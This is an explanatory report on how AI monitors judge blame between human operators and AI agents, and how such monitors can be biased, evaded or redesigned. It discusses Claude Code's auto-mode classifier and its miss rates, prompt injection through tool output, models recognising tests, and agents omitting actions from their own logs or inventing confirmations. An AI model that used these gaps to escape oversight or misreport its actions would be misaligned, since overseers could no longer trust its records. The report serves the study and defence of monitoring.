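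A monitor that is bad at hard cases can appear prejudiced. The clearest demonstration comes from research on whether language models favour their own answers. In earlier experiments, a language model judged its own answer to a question against another model's. Researchers treated how often it chose its own answer when that answer was worse as a measure of self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, pointed out that the judge had already got these questions wrong. It may find them difficult, and a judge that cannot tell which answer is better will sometimes pick its own by chance. To control for this, they replaced the judge's bad answer to each question with an equally bad one from a different model, and asked the judge to compare it with the same rival answer. The question was as hard as before, but the judge had no answer of its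 own to favour. They counted as self-preference only the judge's votes for its own bad answers in excess of its votes for the replacements.

They repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the old method would have reported. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The remainder differed between models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, and 23.3 points remained after the control. The old method would have reported a bias in both models, but only the larger one had much of it. Roytburg and colleagues caution that the remainder could have causes other than self-preference.

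The invented results above could mislead a reader in the same way. The monitor blamed innocent AI parties in 25% of cases, so someone who ran only the versions with a human culprit might report a 25% bias against AI. But it also blamed innocent humans in 13% of the same incidents after the label swap. Those 13 percentage points are ordinary error, and only the other 12 depend on the label. A label swap is in one respect a cleaner control than the one Roytburg and colleagues used, because they had to find a different wrong answer of similar quality, while someone testing a monitor can reuse the same text.

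An impartial monitor can still make too many mistakes. If a company's monitor wrongly blames 40% of innocent human operators and 40% of innocent agents, it is impartial, but its error rate is a serious problem for the company and for the people it accuses.

### Hidden clues and missing options

Wording can reveal a party's original role even after its label has been changed. An executor labelled as human is still recognisably an AI agent if it writes that a request "was no longer in my context", or if its log entries carry the name "svc-agent-04". To check for this, the tester can remove the labels and ask a few people, or another model, to guess which party is the AI. If they guess right much more than half the time, the tester should rewrite the incident.

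Removing every clue may be impossible, since even the story selections that Chae and colleagues used often revealed which model had made them. Their experiment still worked because each label was false half the time, so the clues could not favour either label. A tester of monitors can likewise write each account in two styles, as hurried human messages and as a tidy machine report, and show both versions under both labels. The tester can then measure the effect of the label separately from the effect of the style.

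Swapping the "human" and "AI agent" labels can make an incident impossible. If the log shows 400 separate commands in nine seconds, a human could not have typed them, so a monitor's increased suspicion after the swap is justified. The events in each incident therefore have to be possible for both kinds of party. The swapped version can also look odd, regardless of any bias the monitor has about humans, if employees at the company commonly instruct AI agents but AI agents never instruct employees. Versions in which both parties are human, or both are AI agents, help show how much of the effect comes from the unfamiliar arrangement.

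Forcing a monitor to choose between two parties can also mislead, because leniency to humans and harshness to AI agents produce the same verdicts. Testers can help separate these biases by using the unlabelled versions and by asking the monitor to rate each party's fault separately. If the human's fault rating falls when the "human" label is added and the agent's rating does not change, the monitor is lenient to humans.

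### Tests that the monitor treats differently from real work

A transcript written in advance cannot show how a monitor judges what it has just done. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be in use. If a company lets an agent review its own work, the tester has to set up a task in which the agent sometimes makes a given mistake, keep the runs in which it does, and ask the agent for a verdict both at the end of the same conversation and in a new one.

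The monitor may also realise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Of each company's models, the newest scored highest. The study asked the models directly, so it shows that they can tell the difference, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

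A monitor that meets an invented dispute between a "human" and an "AI agent" may guess that someone is checking it for favouritism and take more care than it would with ordinary logs. This could hide a difference in how it judges two versions of the dispute. Recognising the test would not by itself create such a difference if both versions look equally artificial.

The model that writes the test material also matters. In the same experiment, all the judges found transcripts from Claude models more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, and the model that had produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the answers. If one model writes all 626 incidents, the monitor may recognise them as a set.

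Tests built from real material are harder for a monitor to recognise as tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes earlier projects that replayed real user sessions and added the test question only at the end, or had a new model continue real conversations. With the second approach, models suspected a test about as rarely as they do in normal use. A company could adapt this by editing the few lines that decide who was at fault in transcripts its monitor has already reviewed, then mixing the original and edited versions into the monitor's normal cases.

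## What could a biased monitor let a party get away with, and which designs prevent it?

If a role label affects a monitor's verdict, a party that can influence the label can also influence the verdict. So can a party whose account reaches the monitor first, if the monitor tends to repeat what is already on file.

A biased monitor lets a party escape blame only if three conditions hold. The party must have some influence over a label or an account, and that label or account must affect the monitor's judgement. There must also be no independent record that settles the dispute, or none that the monitor reads. A defence needs to remove only one of these conditions, but must do so in the incidents that matter.

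A monitor's average bias can understate the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor has a directional bias of 12 points in one party's favour when the record is missing and none when it is complete, and that one incident in five lacks a record. The average bias is then 2.4 points. But if the favoured party knows which of its actions leave no record, it gets the full 12-point advantage whenever it takes one of them.

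### Who could shift the blame?

| Party | What it can influence | What could settle the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted insider, such as the operator | The story that opens the incident, and orders given outside the logged chat | Her stored messages, and a record of who was signed in |
| A misbehaving agent | Its reports, summaries and handover messages, and sometimes its own log | Records written by the systems it acted on |
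| An outsider acting through a tool | Text that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file | The exact tool output that the agent received |

The insider benefits if the monitor favours people. GPT-5.1 nearly always blamed the agent for ambiguous failures that involved a human. If even part of that was favouritism, an operator who gave a bad order might see the agent blamed for it. Her stored messages would normally expose her, but not if she gave the order by phone or if several people share an account.

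*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case of the second kind. A company's mail gateway shows four emails from an AI agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The available records fit three explanations: the extra email bypassed the agent's logging, its log entry went missing, or a person was using the account.

An agent can misbehave without being malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in a file or web page, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. In each case, the agent writes much of what a monitor might read about the incident.

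A monitor that chooses only between the operator and the subagent can't blame an outsider who planted text in a file. If that text led the subagent to delete the customer records, the operator's messages would contain no such order, and the command log would show that the subagent ran the deletion. The monitor would probably blame the subagent, and the company might replace it with another that reads the same file.

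### Unnoticed, or noticed and blamed on the wrong party

An incident can continue if nobody notices it. If the monitor detects it but attributes it to the wrong party, the incident appears resolved, and the company may discipline an innocent employee or rewrite the wrong instructions while the party at fault keeps its access.

The evidence on labels mostly suggests that a biased monitor could blame the wrong party. When Farzi and colleagues renamed an attacker "Me", their models detected the attack about as often as before but blamed the attacker less. The Ambiguous Failure Benchmark also starts from a failure that everyone accepts, so it doesn't test whether bias can hide one. The best evidence that bias can hide an incident altogether is that models reviewing their own earlier turns sometimes rated a serious leak as harmless.

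Both risks are present when the dispute is about permission. Anthropic reviewed dangerous actions that its monitor had let through and found that in most of them the monitor had recognised the danger but mistaken a vague request, or approval of a similar action earlier in the session, for permission. A monitor that wrongly accepts the subagent's claim that the operator confirmed the deletion would make the same mistake and would report no incident.

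None of the blame experiments described earlier included a party trying to exploit the bias. They show an opportunity to exploit it, but not how often anyone would try or how well it would work.

### Limit what the monitor reads

Claude Code's auto mode is a good test of this approach because it has many real users and published error rates. The older manual mode asks the user to approve most commands, but in auto mode a second model, the classifier, decides instead.

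The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues). The software removes the agent's prose and all tool output. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, adds that the classifier reads the project's instruction file and skips read-only lookups such as file searches.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes tool outputs because hostile text can get in through them. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier everything, it caught fewer overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

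A fast filter first gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model checks again and reasons before it decides.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
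| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Reasoning removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic tried to fix the classifier's misjudgments of consent by changing its instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

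Subagents make consent harder to judge. Inside a subagent's conversation, the message that assigns the task sits in the user's slot, although another agent wrote it, so every task looks as if the user had authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, each action while it runs, and the whole history when it finishes. In the case of the deleted records, the check before the start matters most. At that point the classifier can still see that the operator wrote "archive" and that "delete" came from the first agent. The final check can only attach a warning to the results. (Older versions of the software skipped the check on the task description, according to the documentation.)

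### How auto mode compares with people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused dangerous commands 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

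The experiment is strong evidence that auto mode beats people who click through prompts, as many users seem to do, since they approve 97% of them. It is much weaker evidence that auto mode beats careful reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment barely tested the ambiguous consent that caused most of the misses examined earlier. It also didn't require the testers or the classifier to identify who was at fault.

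Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for each action, which is close to the judgement that was hardest for the classifier.

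Even if a monitor sees less of what the parties say, giving it more facts about the case from other sources can help. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

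### Trust in the user's account

Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages in full, but only the commands from the agent. This is mostly reasonable for deciding whether to run a command, because the user has the authority and her messages, written before any dispute, record what she asked for. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a user message that specifically describes an action overrides most of the classifier's rules, but not the "hard deny" rules, which by default cover sending data to outsiders.

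But the classifier also takes the user's word on some questions of fact. It assumes that a repository is private unless it sees evidence otherwise. According to the guide, a user's message calling the repository public counts as evidence, but the output of a command that looks up the repository's status doesn't reach the classifier. The user's authority has given her extra credibility here, although the lookup is the better source. Anthropic has since reduced this problem by having Claude Code collect some facts itself. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any unsaved work exists and shows the classifier the result.

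The same inputs would work much less well for a monitor that assigns blame. After the deletion, the operator could write that she had only wanted an archive, and the monitor would read her message but not the subagent's reply or the tool's output. Anthropic also accepts that the classifier can't tell whether an agent found a job's name in a query result or made it up. That rarely matters for blocking a command, but it matters a great deal for assigning blame, because the monitor has to distinguish a subagent that invented a confirmation from one that read a forged one.

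When auto mode launched, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he distrusts AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is non-deterministic. He prefers a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits file and network access by fixed rules. Those rules don't depend on anyone's account, so the way a message is labelled doesn't affect what the sandbox allows. But a sandbox can't allow authorised deletions and block unauthorised ones if the agent needs the same access for both, and someone has to configure it for each new capability.

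A later test only partly addresses his point. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. Companies can combine fixed deny rules with the classifier, because Claude Code applies the rules first.

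### Hide the labels

A designer can remove the names instead of silencing one party. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this on debates between language models in *When Identity Skews Debate*. Five agents answered a question, each then saw one other agent's answer next to its own, and each answered again. The ordinary prompt labeled which answer was the agent's own and which came from a peer, while the anonymous prompt left out those labels.

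They looked at cases where the two answers differed. Conformity is how often the agent then gave its peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it repeated its own. In their model, an agent gives each answer a weight for how much it already believes it (b), and adds a weight for whoever proposed it (w):

conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total weight

Suppose an agent gives its own answer a belief weight of 4 and its peer's a weight of 3. When the answers are labeled by source, it adds 1 for itself and 2 for the peer. Both answers end up at 5, so the labels have cancelled the agent's preference for its own answer. Without labels, it adds the same weight to each, say 1.5, and its own answer leads by 5.5 to 4.5.

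Labels shifted agents towards their peers' answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest change came on medical exam questions, where conformity exceeded obstinacy by 0.608 for Qwen2.5-32B with labels and by 0.024 without. With the labels hidden on those questions, that model abandoned a right answer for its peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but it also gave up a wrong answer for a right one 14.9% less often.

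Choi and colleagues' results do not fully match their description of the bias as eliminated. Without labels, the gap should be about zero, since the agents in a debate all ran on the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, removing the labels changed it from 0.151 in favour of the peer to 0.157 in favour of the agent's own answer.

Because the agents were identical, the label "peer" carried almost no information about who was right, so hiding it lost almost nothing. The labels "operator" and "subagent" can carry such information, and a party's writing style may reveal its role even without the label. Still, anonymity requires only a change to the prompt, and it works on models that a company can't retrain.

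### Let the system attach labels and keep the records

If a monitor needs to know each party's role, the surrounding software should supply it, rather than the parties' text. The software can take the role from the signed-in account or a program's credentials and put it in a field that no party can edit. Claude Code applies the same principle when it ignores classifier settings in a project's files, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own exceptions.

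Labelling a claim as unchecked may do little to stop a model from believing it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, planted a false colour code for an item in a conversation, then asked Claude Opus 5 for the code and left it free to abstain. The model adopted the false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. When a wrapper marked the tool result as unchecked, the model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. The wrapper also reduced the model's use of correct codes from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12.

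Tool results have no fixed authority that a designer could rely on. When Bronder announced both records in advance and placed them side by side, plain text misled the model in all 60 trials and a tool result in 57 of 60. In a separate run with different instructions, the model could consult an independent checking tool. It did so every time and answered all 144 questions correctly. Access to a good source seems to matter more than the format of a doubtful one, although this was one model on one artificial task, and the checking tool was never wrong.

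For the deleted records, a good source would show whether the operator approved the deletion. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation, which is a line in the agent's own chat interface, from a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues after a signed-in person approves it. A grant specifies what it covers, which can be a single action or a batch. In Zhao's example, company policy requires a grant naming the recipient and the exact attachment before an agent may send a document outside the company. One email has a confirmation but no grant, so if the server's log is complete, that email broke the policy, whatever the user meant by clicking "confirm".

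A company could also require a grant for deletions that names the table and includes the word "delete". The monitor would then check whether the operator had approved the deletion, without having to weigh her word against the subagent's. The grant still wouldn't show that she understood what she was approving.

### Why a signed log is not enough

Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as proof of what an agent did. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so a later edit breaks the chain. A digital signature shows who vouched for the entries. Neither method can detect that the agent left an entry out of the log in the first place.

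Zhao gives a short proof. Suppose an agent takes two approved actions and logs both. In a second possible history, it also takes an unapproved action and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict for both. Whether the verdict is "all actions were approved" or "some action was not approved", it would be false in one of the histories, so the only safe answer is that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell.

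An experiment by Dai and colleagues, which Zhao cites, suggests that this is a practical problem. They planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Keeping good records takes little computing time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed record. The layer added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

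These records are weakest when agents delegate, because they capture the program that made the call and its session but not the full chain of instructions behind it. In the case of the deleted records, they would show the subagent's command but might not show that the first agent had changed "archive" to "delete". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the trail coherent. That is practical, but this organisation may itself be at fault, so another party should hold a copy of the records or keep its own.

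If the logs are gone, an investigator can recover only a little. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signature in each agent's writing. In tests with four to six agents, it later identified the author of 82 to 87% of the text. After all agent identifiers were removed, agents were identified only 22 to 24% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The method has to be in place before the incident, and it can't show whether anyone approved anything.

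More logging exposes more private data to more people, so Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to decide the question, with limits on access and storage time. The choice of fields matters because a single missing one can leave a whole class of disputes undecided, however much else the system logs.

### Keep observations apart from conclusions

An incident report could have separate fields for conclusions, such as "the operator confirmed", and observations, such as "at 14:02 her account sent the message 'ok'". It could also point to the record that supports each observation, so that another system can check it.

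The best evidence for this is Arslan's experiment, where deleting the agents' suspicions helped the auditor when the suspicions were wrong but sometimes hurt when they were right. A company might avoid some of that harm by having the monitor read the observations and commit to a provisional verdict before seeing whom the parties suspected. This is an inference, since Arslan didn't test showing the suspicions later.

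Monitors should apply the same discipline to their own findings. For the email in Zhao's example that has a confirmation but no grant, a monitor can find only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. Whether she intended to send the email and whether she is responsible for it are separate questions. An investigator who wrote "the user approved the email" would be answering both without evidence.

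### Train for the same verdict from every viewpoint

The designs so far change what the monitor reads, but ReTAS ("reasoning via thesis, antithesis and synthesis") changes the monitor itself. It is a small model that Li and colleagues trained to counter the actor-observer asymmetry. It first writes the explanation its role would suggest; an executor, for example, would blame missing information. The model then checks that explanation against the evidence and gives a single verdict.

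A model with 4 billion parameters first learned to imitate worked examples written by GPT-5.1. Each case had two examples, one starting from a defensive executor and one from a critical reviewer, and both had to reach the same verdict. The model then trained through reinforcement learning, producing eight attempts per case and learning from those that scored best. An attempt earned one point for correct formatting, two for the right verdict on fault, and four for the right answer to the underlying question.

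The test used the same kinds of financial questions (FinQA) and database queries (Spider) as the earlier experiment on failures with a known cause. The other models in the table judged each case from both roles without this training.

| Model | FinQA: right verdict | FinQA: flip rate | Spider: right verdict | Spider: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTAS (4B) | 71.2% | 12.4% | 61.4% | 21.9% |
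| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.9% | 20.1% | 55.6% | 25.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 18.1% | 34.8% | 26.9% |
| GLM-4.6 | 43.1% | 52.7% | 34.2% | 32.3% |

ReTAS beat much larger models, but its verdict still changed between the actor and observer roles in about one case in eight on FinQA and more than one in five on Spider. In fewer than half of those cases, it excused the agent when judging as the actor and blamed it when judging as the observer, so most of the remaining changes were not the bias that the training had targeted.

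Nothing had gone wrong in 672 of the 1,034 Spider test cases. If the 61.4% accuracy covers all 1,034, a model that always answered "no fault" would have scored higher, at 65%.

Removing the part of the training reward for correct verdicts raised the share of FinQA cases in which the model excused the actor and blamed the observer from 5.4% to 16.8%. Asking an untrained model to reason in the three steps lowered this share from 22.7% to 14.1%, so the prompt could help a company that can't train its monitor.

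Li and colleagues also tested ReTAS on their ambiguous failures. When a human was involved, it blamed the agent less often than the other models did. They take this as a sign of fairness, but these failures have no right answers to confirm it. The training also varied only the judge's own role, never the labels on the parties. A company could use the same method to train a judge on incidents where the culprit is known and the labels have been swapped, but nobody has reported doing so.

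### Use another model, and let it leave the case open

Models are lenient towards their own earlier turns, which is a good reason not to let an agent review itself. Most of that lenience disappears when the same model reads the work in a new conversation, so a separate conversation probably matters more than a separate model. A different model may still help if it makes different mistakes. Claude Code's classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, whichever Claude model does the work, so both are the same model if the user chooses Sonnet 5 for the work. Anthropic's published tests don't compare classifiers from different model families, so they don't show how much the choice of classifier model helps.

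A monitor should also be able to answer "undetermined". Zhao proposes three verdicts on a claim that all of an agent's actions followed a policy: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One proven violation contradicts the claim. The claim is supported only if evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Zhao's rules have not been tested on real or simulated incidents.

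Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested picked a side even when "Can't be answered" was an option, so offering that option is not enough. Zhao's approach is stricter because the auditor and the company agree on which records a verdict requires before they read any. If the grant log for the hour of the deletion is missing, the monitor can't return a verdict on whether the operator approved the deletion, however persuasive the accounts are.

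An open verdict can favour whoever lost the records. It can also amount to a verdict against the operator, if the company habitually holds the operator responsible whenever the monitor can't decide. Zhao would report a lost log as a failure separate from the original dispute, which gives the party in charge of the log a reason to look after it. It is up to the company to decide who should bear the remaining uncertainty, and it is better to decide before an incident.

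### Facts first, authority second

Hiding the labels that identify the human and the agent also hides who had authority. A monitor that sees only "Party A" and "Party B" can't tell an approval from a breach of the rules. Anthropic's classifier had a similar problem when it saw only tool calls.

Judging in two stages could resolve much of the conflict. In the first stage, the monitor would see the records with neutral names and establish who wrote what, which command ran, and where the record has gaps. The software would then lock those findings. In the second stage, the monitor would learn the roles from the sign-in system and read the company's rules. It could then decide who had broken a duty, but it could not change those findings.

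For the deleted records, the first stage might find that A wrote "archive", B passed this on to C as "delete", C ran the command, and the log contains no confirmation from A. The second stage would add that A was the operator, B the first agent and C the subagent, and that the rules required C to have written approval from A. It could then hold B responsible for changing the order and C for failing to check it. If part of the chat were missing, the first stage would mark the confirmation as unknown, and the second could not fill the gap by assuming that operators tell the truth.

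This proposal is an inference that no experiment described here has tested, but two results point in its favour. The monitors that Yang and colleagues studied did better when one model extracted the relevant facts and another judged them, although the researchers had told the first model what to look for. Zhao separates whether an action occurred from whether anyone had authorised it, but has tried this only on an invented case.

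A two-stage monitor that decides the facts before learning the parties' roles could fail in several ways. Writing style or message content may reveal the roles during the first stage. A factual mistake would carry into the second stage uncorrected unless the monitor could send the case back, ideally to a fresh copy that still doesn't know the roles. And if someone has measured how often operators and subagents misreport, the first stage couldn't use those rates, which would be useful evidence when the records are thin.

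The design does make bias easier to locate. If a tester swaps the roles, the first stage's findings should stay the same, and the second stage should change its verdict only where the company's rules treat the two roles differently.
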